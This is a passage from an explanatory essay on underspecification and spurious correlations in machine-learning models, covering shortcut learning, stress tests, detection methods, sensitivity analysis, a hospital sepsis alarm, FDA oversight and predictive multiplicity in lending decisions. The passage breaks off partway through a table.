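Puli and colleagues explain this by how gradient descent on cross-entropy behaves when a linear model can separate the classes. It moves towards the solution with the smallest weights that gives every training case a margin of at least 1. Reaching that margin takes a weight of 1 on the stable feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 training cases, which the classifier can memorise from the noise. They prove that, with few enough of these cases and enough noise inputs,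 a classifier that uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions has smaller weights than any that relies mainly on the stable feature. The formula for the lesion and the marker is a simpler example of the same tendency, since it gives the smallest weights that fit the training scans.

A held-out test would give some warning here. The classifier was right on about 90% of test cases where the shortcut worked and 30% of the rest, so it would score about 84% on data like the training data. The stable feature alone gives 100%, but engineers would recognise 84% as a poor score only if they knew a better model existed.

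Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that discourage very large margins, including the penalty from *Gradient Starvation*. They compared four of these with ordinary training on three standard datasets. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on the group where it did worst, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut.

| Task | Ordinary training | The four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
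| Hair colour in photographs of celebrities | 72.8 | 79.4 to 82.8 |
| Water birds and land birds | 70.8 | 75.9 to 80.5 |
| Toxic comments online | 60.1 | 67.8 to 69.9 |

The figures are averages over only two seeds, and the results of ordinary training on the first task had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the size of the gain there is uncertain. Adjusting the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the penalty on large weights also changed the result of ordinary training on that task by more than 20 points. The bias therefore depends on the training settings as well as the features.

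None of this resolves a perfect tie like the one between the lesion and the marker, because every value of w gives the same margins on the training scans.

### Whether a better score is enough

Even if training has a bias towards poor features, models with better held-out scores may still perform better elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that, across many models, accuracy on held-out data was strongly correlated with accuracy under distribution shift for photographs of objects, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. The correlation held for different architectures, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificially damaged photographs and for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals.

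This finding is compatible with underspecification, because a correlation across models of very different quality is weak evidence about models whose held-out scores are almost equal. The fifty ResNet-50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues had nearly the same score on ordinary pictures, so that score was no guide to which of them would perform best on pixelated ones.

The direction of the relation can also change. In an earlier example, the outcome was Y = V + 2U + noise, where U was unrecorded and X had no effect on Y. At one hospital the best coefficient for X was 1, because X was correlated with U. Suppose V and X each have a variance of 1, and engineers train a model at that hospital and use it at a new one where X is unrelated to U. For several models, the table shows how much the squared error exceeds the lowest that a linear model could reach at each hospital.

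| Weight on V | Weight on X | Excess error, held-out test | Excess error, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

While a model is learning to use V, its held-out error and its error at the new hospital both fall. Once it begins to use X, the held-out error keeps falling but the error at the new hospital rises. A researcher would find accuracy on the line by comparing only the first three models, and the reverse by comparing only the last three.

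*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result with real data. The researchers retrained only the final layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, using different seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on held-out images but lowered it at new hospitals. The pattern was clearer in another 24,000 classifiers trained to depend on different features.

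An earlier survey of many datasets by Wenzel and colleagues found no inverse relation. Teney and colleagues suggest that the survey's choice of models hid it. When they kept only the classifiers with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern was replaced by a vertical line, because the classifiers had similar held-out scores but very different scores at new hospitals. They also found inverse relations, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets. When the relation is inverse, engineers who choose the model with the best held-out score will miss the model that does best on new data.

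Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled data combined with irrelevant inputs can also be enough to make the relation negative. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the error under distribution shift in these conditions. The irrelevant inputs resemble the noise that Puli and colleagues' classifier used to memorise its exceptions.

More recent work has looked for other ways to predict performance under shift, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that these methods fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations. On groups of images without such correlations, five of the methods had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

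For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examined whether success on one shifted test predicts success on another. It found no clear trend after controlling for ordinary held-out performance. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. Passing a single stress test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned features that will work elsewhere.

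### Larger models

A larger network can represent more rules, but it won't necessarily learn better ones from the same data. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, a layer of 2,000 units relied on the simple feature just as smaller layers did, and Hermann and colleagues found more bias in deeper networks. Both studies used small networks and artificial data, so they do not show what happens when developers also increase the amount and variety of data.

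Pretraining on a broad collection of data can help, but the benefit may not last. In their review, Teney and colleagues cite a study by Andreassen and colleagues in which pretrained networks were unusually accurate under distribution shift early in fine-tuning, but by the end were no more accurate than expected from their held-out scores. Teney and colleagues also cite McCoy and colleagues, who found that copies of BERT with different seeds scored alike on an ordinary test of whether one sentence follows from another, but very differently on a test that penalises superficial rules. In the more recent speech study by Ginjala and colleagues, a larger model varied less between seeds on outside recordings, but still varied.

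Model size may have little effect when the text does not determine the answer. In the sentence "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", either "he" or "she" could fill the gap, but training rewards only the word the original writer used. McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, calls such a task unspecified and suggests that models rely on whatever correlations the text provides.

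The proposed source of the correlation is selection. Boys and girls are equally common in every decade, but who gets written about may depend on both gender and period. If so, dates and pronouns will be correlated in the training text even though they are unrelated in the population, much as illness was correlated with the research scanner in the archive of scans.

McMilin put different dates and places into gender-neutral sentences and recorded the probability that language models gave each pronoun. Many of the models, from BERT to GPT-3.5, associated pronouns with dates. The strength of the association changed little across a thousandfold range of model sizes. Instruction tuning and training on human feedback, which turn a language model into an assistant, seemed to have more effect. These models are several generations old and differ in data and design as well as size, so the comparison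 is only a rough guide to the effect of scale.

If McMilin's explanation is right, making the model larger should not help. Using the date improves predictions of the training text, so a larger model should learn the association at least as well as a smaller one. This is closer to the structural-conflict view than to underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it. McMilin also notes that balancing the data will not remove the association, because the selected text alone is not enough to determine what the unselected population looks like.

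The association does make it possible to detect some unspecified tasks. McMilin ran each sentence with an early date and a late one. Two of the sentences were:

- "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination."
- "The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week."

In the vaccination sentence the missing word refers to the man, but in the vacation sentence it refers to the doctor, whose gender is unknown. In the model RoBERTa-large, changing the date moved the probability of a pronoun by 0.1 percentage points for the vaccination sentence and 14.0 for the vacation sentence. Across 480 sentences and eleven models, the method distinguished specified from unspecified tasks with a balanced accuracy of 60% to 85%, where guessing gives 50%. The method can fail when a model is confident for another reason. In the version of GPT-3.5 trained on human feedback,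 the date had no measurable effect on the vacation sentence, even though the text still doesn't give the doctor's gender.

### What would settle the dispute

The linear example suggests an experiment. Before training, researchers would choose a measure of availability and use it to predict how much a network will rely on each of several known features. They would then train many copies with different seeds, change each feature in the input and record the effect on the output. If the predictions were accurate and the copies differed little, the choice of features would be predictable. The choice would be arbitrary for an engineer's purposes if copies with the same data and settings relied on quite different features and the measure did not predict which.

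Shah and colleagues' results support the first outcome when one feature is much simpler than the others. D'Amour and colleagues' results support the second for features such as the time of day and the mix of laboratory tests in hospital records, where several combinations may be about equally easy to learn. Both could be right, and it would then be useful to know how much features must differ in availability before the seed stops mattering.

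To find out whether scale helps, researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several model sizes on the same data, and then enlarge the data separately. The PolyPythias models would allow the first part for small language models. To show an improvement, the average reliance on the marker would have to fall along with the variation between seeds, since larger models could vary less simply by relying on the marker more consistently.

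## Whether reliance on an unrecorded factor can be found before deployment

The experiment proposed above would measure reliance on features that researchers had listed in advance, but an engineer judging a finished model often has no such list. A model can depend on an unrecorded factor only through traces of it in the input, so the dependence can in principle be found. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can find it without already suspecting the factor.

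### Three types of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test. A stratified test splits the test data by some property, such as skin type, and compares the model's performance across the groups. It can reveal a failure that is hard to see in the overall accuracy. If a model is right about half the time for a group that makes up 2% of patients, and 95% of the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 94.1%. But someone must have recorded the property or be willing to label it afterwards. In the lesion example, nobody recorded the scanner. Splitting the held-out scans by marker would not help either, because every model is right about every scan in both groups.

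A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as blurred images or patients from another hospital. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital is a warning even if nobody has guessed the reason, although it does not identify the feature responsible. But if the second hospital also sent all its ill patients, and only those, to a scanner that prints the marker, every model in the lesion example would still score 100% there. The engineer needs a hospital where the misleading correlation does not hold, and has to choose it without knowing what the correlation is.

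A contrastive test changes something in each input and checks how the output changes. For example, adding the marker to a scan with neither feature shows how much the model depends on the marker. This answer is more specific than those from other tests, but getting it requires a more specific suspicion beforehand, because someone has to think of adding the marker.

Running many tests is of limited help because success on one does little to predict success on the others. D'Amour and colleagues adapted BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main ordinary test. They were then given twelve stress tests, including HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words although the second often does not follow from the first. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy on HANS and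 on each of the other eleven tests was between −0.1 and 0.2. Results on two versions of a spelling test were closely correlated (0.8), but both versions tested the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that good coverage requires knowledge of the application, and they recommend developing better ways to build tests rather than settling on a standard set.

### Edits that change more than one thing

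Contrastive tests are also hard to interpret because an edit rarely changes only the intended feature. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the time of day and removed laboratory tests in the kidney-injury records, intending to change only the signs of hospital routine. But they acknowledge that kidney function varies over the day and that the removed results contain information about the patient. A changed prediction could therefore mean that the model had relied on hospital routine or that it had lost medical evidence.

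The error has the same form as omitted-variable bias. Suppose a model's output is

0.2L + 0.8S,

where L is 1 if the scan shows a lesion and S is 1 if the scan is sharp. An investigator erases lesions with software that blends in the surrounding tissue, and in half of the scans this also softens the whole image, changing S from 1 to 0. The average output falls by

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

An investigator who believed that the edit changed only the lesion would report three times the model's true reliance on it. Sharpness was an unrecorded factor in the original data, and it is unrecorded in the test too. Editing more scans would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but would not correct it. A sham edit, using the same software on a patch of healthy tissue, would help. If it softened the image just as often, it would lower the output by 0.4 without removing any lesion.

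An edit can also change too little. Most regions of an NIH chest X-ray reveal the hospital system, so a network could still rely on the hospital even if covering the printed label left its prediction unchanged.

### Bounding the influence of the rest of a text

The problem is especially clear in language, where changing one property of a passage usually changes others. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) studies how a property of a text affects its readers, such as whether factual errors change what they believe. Texts with errors may also be more inflammatory, so a simple comparison of texts with and without errors measures the combined effect of the errors and whatever tends to accompany them. The paper calls this the natural effect. The isolated effect is the difference that remains when the rest of the text has the same distribution in both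 groups.

To estimate it, they summarise the rest of each text as a list of numbers. One model uses the summary to predict the reader's response. Another estimates how likely the text was to have the property, so that texts with unusual combinations can count for more. The combined estimate is correct, apart from sampling error, if either model is correct. But any summary omits something, and they prove that the resulting bias is at most

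σ × ν × C_Y × C_D.

Here σ² is the average squared error of the first model, and ν² is the average squared weight that the second model gives to a text. C_Y and C_D measure how much the omitted information would add to each model. The analyst can estimate σ and ν from the data but has to choose C_Y and C_D.

Correlated properties are troublesome because they raise ν. ν is the square root of the average squared weight, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) when the rest of a text implies a probability p that the property is present. If p is 0.5 for every text, ν is 2. If p is always 0.99 or 0.01, ν is about 10, so the same omission could cause five times as much bias. If p is exactly 0 or 1, the bound is infinite, as it would be for the lesion and the marker. A richer summary may therefore predict the response better, which lowers σ, but it may also predict the property almost perfectly, which raises ν.

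Lin and colleagues divide the size of the estimate by σν to get a robustness value, which is what C_Y × C_D would have to reach before the bias could cancel the estimate. An estimate of 0.3 with σ = 0.5 and ν = 2 has a robustness value of 0.3. If ν were 10, it would be only 0.06.

They first tested the method on Amazon reviews, with artificial "helpful" votes that they generated from ten categories of words, so they knew each category's true effect. As they increased the number of other categories in the summary from two to nine, the estimates moved closer to the truth and the robustness values rose. The second test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs that a clinical trial had already compared. Most summaries gave an estimated effect in the right direction, but every 95% interval included both zero and the trial's result.

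For one of the better summaries, the researchers asked what would happen if it had omitted something as informative as the words about exercise or healing. The lower bound on the estimate stayed above zero, as it did when they masked drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss". This gives the abstract numbers a useful scale, but it compares the unknown omission with omissions the researchers could think of. The bound also doesn't account for sampling error, which was large enough to leave the direction of the effect in doubt.

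The method assumes that the text contains everything that affects both the property and the response. That is doubtful for Reddit users, whose choice of drug may depend on things they never mention. The assumption is safer when the response comes from a language model that receives only the text, because nothing outside the text can affect the output. An engineer could therefore use the bound to judge how far an edit's side effects might explain a change in a model's prediction, but would still have to name the property to study.

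### Whether explanations reveal what users do not suspect

Explanations seem to offer a way around this requirement, since a map of the important pixels might reveal a marker nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting spurious features in training images. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by arthritis severity, and dog photographs labelled by breed. In each dataset, one class carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

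Before examining any explanation, the researchers confirmed which models relied on the planted feature. They added the feature to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes, then counted how often the model switched to the class that had carried the feature in training. A model counted as defective if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for each of the three features.

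On images with the tag, four attribution methods highlighted it in defective models. The similarity of their maps to one showing only the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, similarity was only 0.13 to 0.35. (An appendix table with a differently named measure gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blur in the hand X-rays, so the size of this gap is uncertain.) The methods also highlighted the tag in sound models, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81. A user who saw such a map could reject a model that did not use the tag.

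Adebayo and colleagues then considered a user who has only images without the planted feature, comparing the maps that defective and sound models produced for the same ordinary images. When the planted feature was the tag in hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for one method and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three. They conclude that the maps would not alert the user. The low scores do not establish this, because by the paper's own rule of thumb they mean that the maps looked rather different. However, a real user has no sound copy of the model for comparison and would have to notice the problem from one set of maps.

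An experiment with 200 participants gives more direct evidence about users. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers showed them a classifier of dog breeds and asked how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious features. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: attribution maps from SmoothGrad, a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how sensitive the output is to a concept the user specifies with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

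| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the defective model. Its median rating was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each type of explanation, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw influential images also gave the sound model a median of 3. Only participants who received both a warning and TCAV scores gave the defective model a median below 3. The medians are also noisy. Among participants who received a warning and saw only predictions, the defective model scored higher than the sound one.

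The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title might suggest. It tested explanation methods that were common at the time, only on images, and 99 of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown features. It also compares explanations from models with and without the spurious feature. A difference would show that the explanations contain the relevant information, but not that someone with a single model could recognise it.

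### Automated search

Software could suggest which factors a model might be relying on. Adebayo and colleagues tested an early method that cuts images into pieces and treats groups of similar pieces as candidate concepts. It isolated a hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Language models can now suggest candidates in words or code. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a system that searches for spurious features in text classifiers in four steps:

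1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes short programs that each test for a pattern, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation.
2. The system keeps patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
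4. A language model edits the pattern out while trying to preserve the meaning, and the system measures how much the classifier's probability for the label falls.

The last step is an intervention that uses edits to test whether a model relies on each pattern. On the task of comparing two sentences, the system found ten patterns associated with a label. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher in the data when this pattern was present, but the test did not show that either model relied on it, so a search of the data alone would have flagged it wrongly.

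The system also found patterns in comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic groups. Together they covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had labelled, although the system had no access to those labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to form balanced groups and retrained BERT's final layer on them. Accuracy on the worst combination of group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used human labels. The advantage did not hold with another correction method, where accuracy was 66.0% with groups based on the patterns and 69.3% with groups based on simple word statistics.

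This is good evidence that software can find and confirm some dependencies without a list written by humans. It is weaker evidence that software can find unknown ones. The researchers chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which spurious features these models use. The language model that proposed the patterns may also have been trained on text describing those biases, in which case its proposals came from earlier researchers.

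In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label, but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of the text fixed. When several patterns occur together, the system usually removes them all. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the measured effect as an upper limit on each pattern's contribution, but that is true only if the other changes do not push the prediction in the opposite direction.

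Negative results also need careful interpretation. In film reviews, the system found words that strongly indicated a positive or negative label, but in all 13 cases it could test, removing them hardly changed the prediction. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the sentiment that the model is supposed to detect. However, an edit that removes such a word but preserves the sentiment has to express it in another way, so the model may have used the replacement. The system also cannot detect patterns that nobody can write as a short test on the text, including many differences of topic and style. In one set of human preferences between answers, none of 95 candidates passed the statistical checks, and the researchers could not tell whether the data had no pattern to find or had one that the tests could not express.

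Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, provide examples closer to genuine discoveries. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five reward models. They found the known preference for long answers and new biases related to answer order and to the styles of particular language models. An intervention on the reward models' internal states reduced the simpler biases but had little effect on others. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started with 50 pairs of answers, generated possible reasons for a reward model's preferences and filtered them with counterfactual tests, which left six candidate biases. Neither result shows how many biases the researchers missed.

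Other recent methods look for spurious features inside the network. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps connections between concepts in an image model and automatically lists concepts that the model relies on to recognize an object but that rarely accompany it in an unbiased environment, with examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. A person no longer has to inspect each picture but still has to decide what an unbiased environment looks like. The map also does not measure how the prediction would change if someone removed the concept from the picture, so a connection is only a reason to run that test.

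*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the main directions in which fine-tuning changes a network's weights reveal a spurious factor without any labels. This guarantee does not hold when the factor is naturally related to the task. That may be important in medicine, where chest drains, for example, do accompany a collapsed lung. The paper suggests inspecting the main directions anyway and using knowledge of the subject to decide which to remove.

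Internal methods also need confirmation because a strong signal can come from a feature with little effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares scores used to pick out features in a language model's activations with the effects of intervening on those features, and concludes that a higher score does not necessarily mean a larger effect. A search that ranks thousands of internal features by such a score may therefore put a feature with a large effect far down the list.

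### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

An analyst who cannot rule out an unrecorded factor can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result. This calculation, called sensitivity analysis, usually concerns the relation between a feature and the real-world outcome, so it can help the analyst judge whether a feature the model uses is likely to be spurious.

Suppose people with a certain feature are twice as likely to be ill as people without it, after adjustment for everything recorded. The risk ratio, RR, is 2. Could an unrecorded factor produce this even if the feature has no effect? Let the factor be a times as common among people with the feature, and let it multiply the risk of illness by b. It produces the largest possible ratio when everyone with the feature has the factor and a share 1/a of the others do. If r is the risk without the factor, the risk is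 br in the first group and r(a + b − 1)/a in the second. The ratio between them is

ab/(a + b − 1).

The E-value is the strength the factor needs if a and b are equal. Setting both to E gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and the solution is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, E is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. The factor would have to be about 3.4 times as common among people with the feature and make illness about 3.4 times as likely. A factor with a weaker link to either the feature or illness could still be enough if its link to the other were stronger.

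Whether an E-value of 3.4 is reassuring depends on the subject. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was about 28 times as common in images from Mount Sinai as in those from the NIH (34.2% against 1.2%). If b is 28, a needs to be only about 2.1 to produce a risk ratio of 2, so an E-value of 3.4 would offer little reassurance for data pooled from such different hospitals.

Cinelli and Hazlett address a similar question for linear regression with their robustness value. The recorded variables leave some of the variation in both the feature and the outcome unexplained. The robustness value is the share of each remainder that an unrecorded factor would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. If it is 10%, a factor that explains less than 10% of each is too weak to do this. Analysts often compare this share with what a recorded variable explains, much as Lin and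 colleagues did by leaving out groups of words. The UNIVERSE method applies similar reasoning to a feature's importance across many good models.

Neither number can establish whether such a factor exists. A high value makes such a factor a less plausible explanation, but the result could still come from selection, measurement error or chance. A low value does not show that the feature has no effect. The numbers also do not show which features a particular model relies on. Two models trained on the same data could depend on different features, and the E-value for the link between a feature and the disease would be the same for both.

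### A fair test of detection methods

A test to settle the dispute could start from the planted features in Adebayo and colleagues' study. One team would train both defective and sound models, then give a second team one model, ordinary data and no hint about any defect. The second team would have to name the feature and predict the effect of changing it. The first team would then make the change, along with sham edits to measure side effects. Scoring both misses and false alarms would keep a method from succeeding by flagging everything.

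Planted features may be easier to find than natural ones, so researchers should also test search methods on real models whose faults were discovered only after release. They could give a method the model and the data that were available before the discovery and see whether it finds the fault. Any language model used in the search would have to predate the published reports of the fault. If current methods found most such faults, including reliance on something as diffuse as a blurred background, the sceptics would be wrong that someone must suspect a fault before a search can find it. If the methods found mainly printed tags and familiar word patterns, a search that found nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden dependencies.

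## What follows for the decision to deploy

Hospitals and lenders have to decide whether to use a model before anyone has a reliable way to find all the features its predictions depend on. They usually have a score on held-out data, perhaps some stress tests, and sometimes attributions or experiments on the network's internal parts. Each kind of evidence supports a different claim about the model.

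| Evidence | What a deployer may claim | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | Average accuracy on new cases from the same distribution | Which features the model uses, and its accuracy elsewhere |
| Stress test | Performance under the change tested | Performance under other changes |
| Attribution | Each feature's share of this model's output, by a stated rule | What the model would do if a feature changed |
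| Internal intervention | Changing this component changes the output on the inputs tested | Whether the model normally uses the component, and whether others can replace it |

The number of cases in a test also limits what can be concluded from it. If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is above roughly 3/n. A hospital that runs 300 stress-test scans without a failure can be fairly confident that the model fails on less than 1% of such scans. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 scans without a failure. Both limits apply only to scans like those in the test.

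### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from Epic, a medical-records software company, to alert staff to patients who are likely to develop sepsis. The first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

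Wong and colleagues independently tested that version and, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, found an AUC of 0.63, lower than earlier reports had suggested. The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it flagged 33 and missed 67, and it also flagged about 240 patients without sepsis.

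*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside evaluations gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. If the coefficients were the same in every evaluation, random seeds cannot explain this spread. Differences in patients, record-keeping and definitions of sepsis can explain it, but the AUCs alone do not show which of these mattered.

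In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement. It also found many false alarms and wide variation between institutions, and it recommends that every hospital validate the model locally. Many hospitals do not validate such tools locally.

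Local training makes that advice more important. It removes one kind of distribution shift, because the model learns from the hospital that will use it. But a fifth hospital that adopts the second version gets a newly trained model, and the results from the other four are evidence about the training pipeline rather than about that model. The new model could also learn local confounders, as the X-ray networks could have done with the departments at Mount Sinai. Its inputs include the medicines patients have received. If doctors give antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, the model could raise the alarm in response to the antibiotics, which reveal the doctor's suspicion much as a chest drain reveals an earlier diagnosis. A good local AUC would not rule this out. The hospital could check by scoring only the alarms that came before any treatment.

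How a hospital evaluates the model also matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* reports that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but 0.62 for individual predictions. There were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A patient-level evaluation can use the highest prediction from the whole stay, but a nurse has to act on the current one.

Local tests need enough cases to be informative. With 100 sepsis cases, a hospital can estimate a sensitivity of 33% only to within about 9 percentage points. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, collecting those cases takes 2,000 stays.

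Once staff act on the alarms, monitoring becomes harder because the model changes the data used to judge it. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis, the alarm flags 60 of them in time, and treatment prevents it in 30 of the 60. The records will then show 70 cases of sepsis, 30 of them flagged. The measured sensitivity is 43% instead of 60%, and the 30 patients whose sepsis was prevented look like false alarms. Hospitals can avoid this at first by running the model without showing anyone its predictions. Later they would need something like a randomised comparison, in which only some wards receive the alarms.

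### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported a talk by Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre. She said that developers must train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in that population. This addresses the most obvious kind of distribution shift, but not confounders that are also present in the intended population.

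Manufacturers often want to update a model after release. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA agrees to certain changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can change an approved device without submitting a supplement if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements. In August 2025 the FDA published final, nonbinding guidance on what such plans should contain for AI devices.

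Underspecification is a reason to look closely at those performance requirements. If a plan allows retraining and requires only that average held-out accuracy stay the same, a manufacturer could replace a model that relies on lesions with one that relies on markers and still comply. A better plan would require the manufacturer to repeat the stress tests on every retrained model.

The rules for the rest of a device's life are less settled. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance that covers transparency, bias and monitoring after release. The agency put the final version on its B-list of planned guidance, which is for lower-priority documents, and Tarver said in April 2026 that it still planned to issue it. The FDA has also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and which data sources and human reviews to rely on, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests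 Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. For now, much of the work of detecting failures after release therefore falls to hospitals and manufacturers.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

A doctor can overrule a bad alarm, but a person refused a loan may never learn that another, equally accurate model would have accepted her. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of models that perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions.

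Their smallest example can be retold as a lending problem. A lender has records of 100 borrowers in four groups of 25, defined by whether each of two features is present. Borrowers with exactly one of the features repaid, and the others defaulted. No linear rule classifies all four groups correctly. Each of the four best rules misclassifies a different group, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them give different predictions for 50 borrowers, and every borrower's prediction depends on which of the four the lender chooses.

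Marx and colleagues propose two measures. Each compares a baseline model with the rest of its Rashomon set:

- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one of those models would reverse.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single one of those models replaced the baseline.

In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

Accuracy limits discrepancy. When two models give different yes-or-no answers about someone, one of them must be wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed the two models' errors added together. If the baseline has error R and the margin is ε, then

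discrepancy ≤ R + (R + ε) = 2R + ε.

If the baseline is wrong about 25% of people (R = 25%) and the other model must be at least as accurate (ε = 0), the two can disagree on at most 50% of people, as they do in the example. If the baseline is wrong about only 2%, an equally good model can disagree with it on at most 4%. Predictive multiplicity is therefore worst where predictions are poor, as they are for criminal reoffending.

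Marx and colleagues used eight datasets about defendants and prisoners to measure how much predictions differ among linear models whose error is within one percentage point of the best model's. Ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one of these competing models, ranged from 4% to 53%. For new arrests among the Florida defendants scored by COMPAS, the best model had an error of about 33%. Ambiguity was 44%, and discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that switching to a single competing model could change, was 17%. For arrests for violent crime, the choice of model affected 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

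These figures come from a search over all linear models in the class. When the researchers instead fitted 1,100 ordinary regressions with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. So a firm that sees little disagreement after retraining its model a few times can't conclude that there is little disagreement across the whole class.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models with the same yes-or-no predictions can give the same person quite different probabilities. This matters to a borrower if the lender uses the predicted probability of default to set the interest rate.

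Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy just as they report test error. They do not recommend a general rule for choosing among the models, but suggest that a firm might give the favourable decision to people about whom good models disagree, or not deploy at all. The first option is easy when ambiguity is 4%, but at 44% the firm would have to set the model aside for a large part of the population, which is a sign that the data do not support individual decisions of this kind.

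### Reasons for refusal

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must give the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, but need not explain how the factor counted against the applicant. In the terms used here, the lender has to report what caused the prediction, not what would cause a default.

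The comment accepts several methods for choosing the reasons. One looks for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In a scorecard that adds up points, this gap is the interventional Shapley score. Another method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. The two can disagree, as in this invented case with a pass mark of 50:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
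|---|---|---|---|
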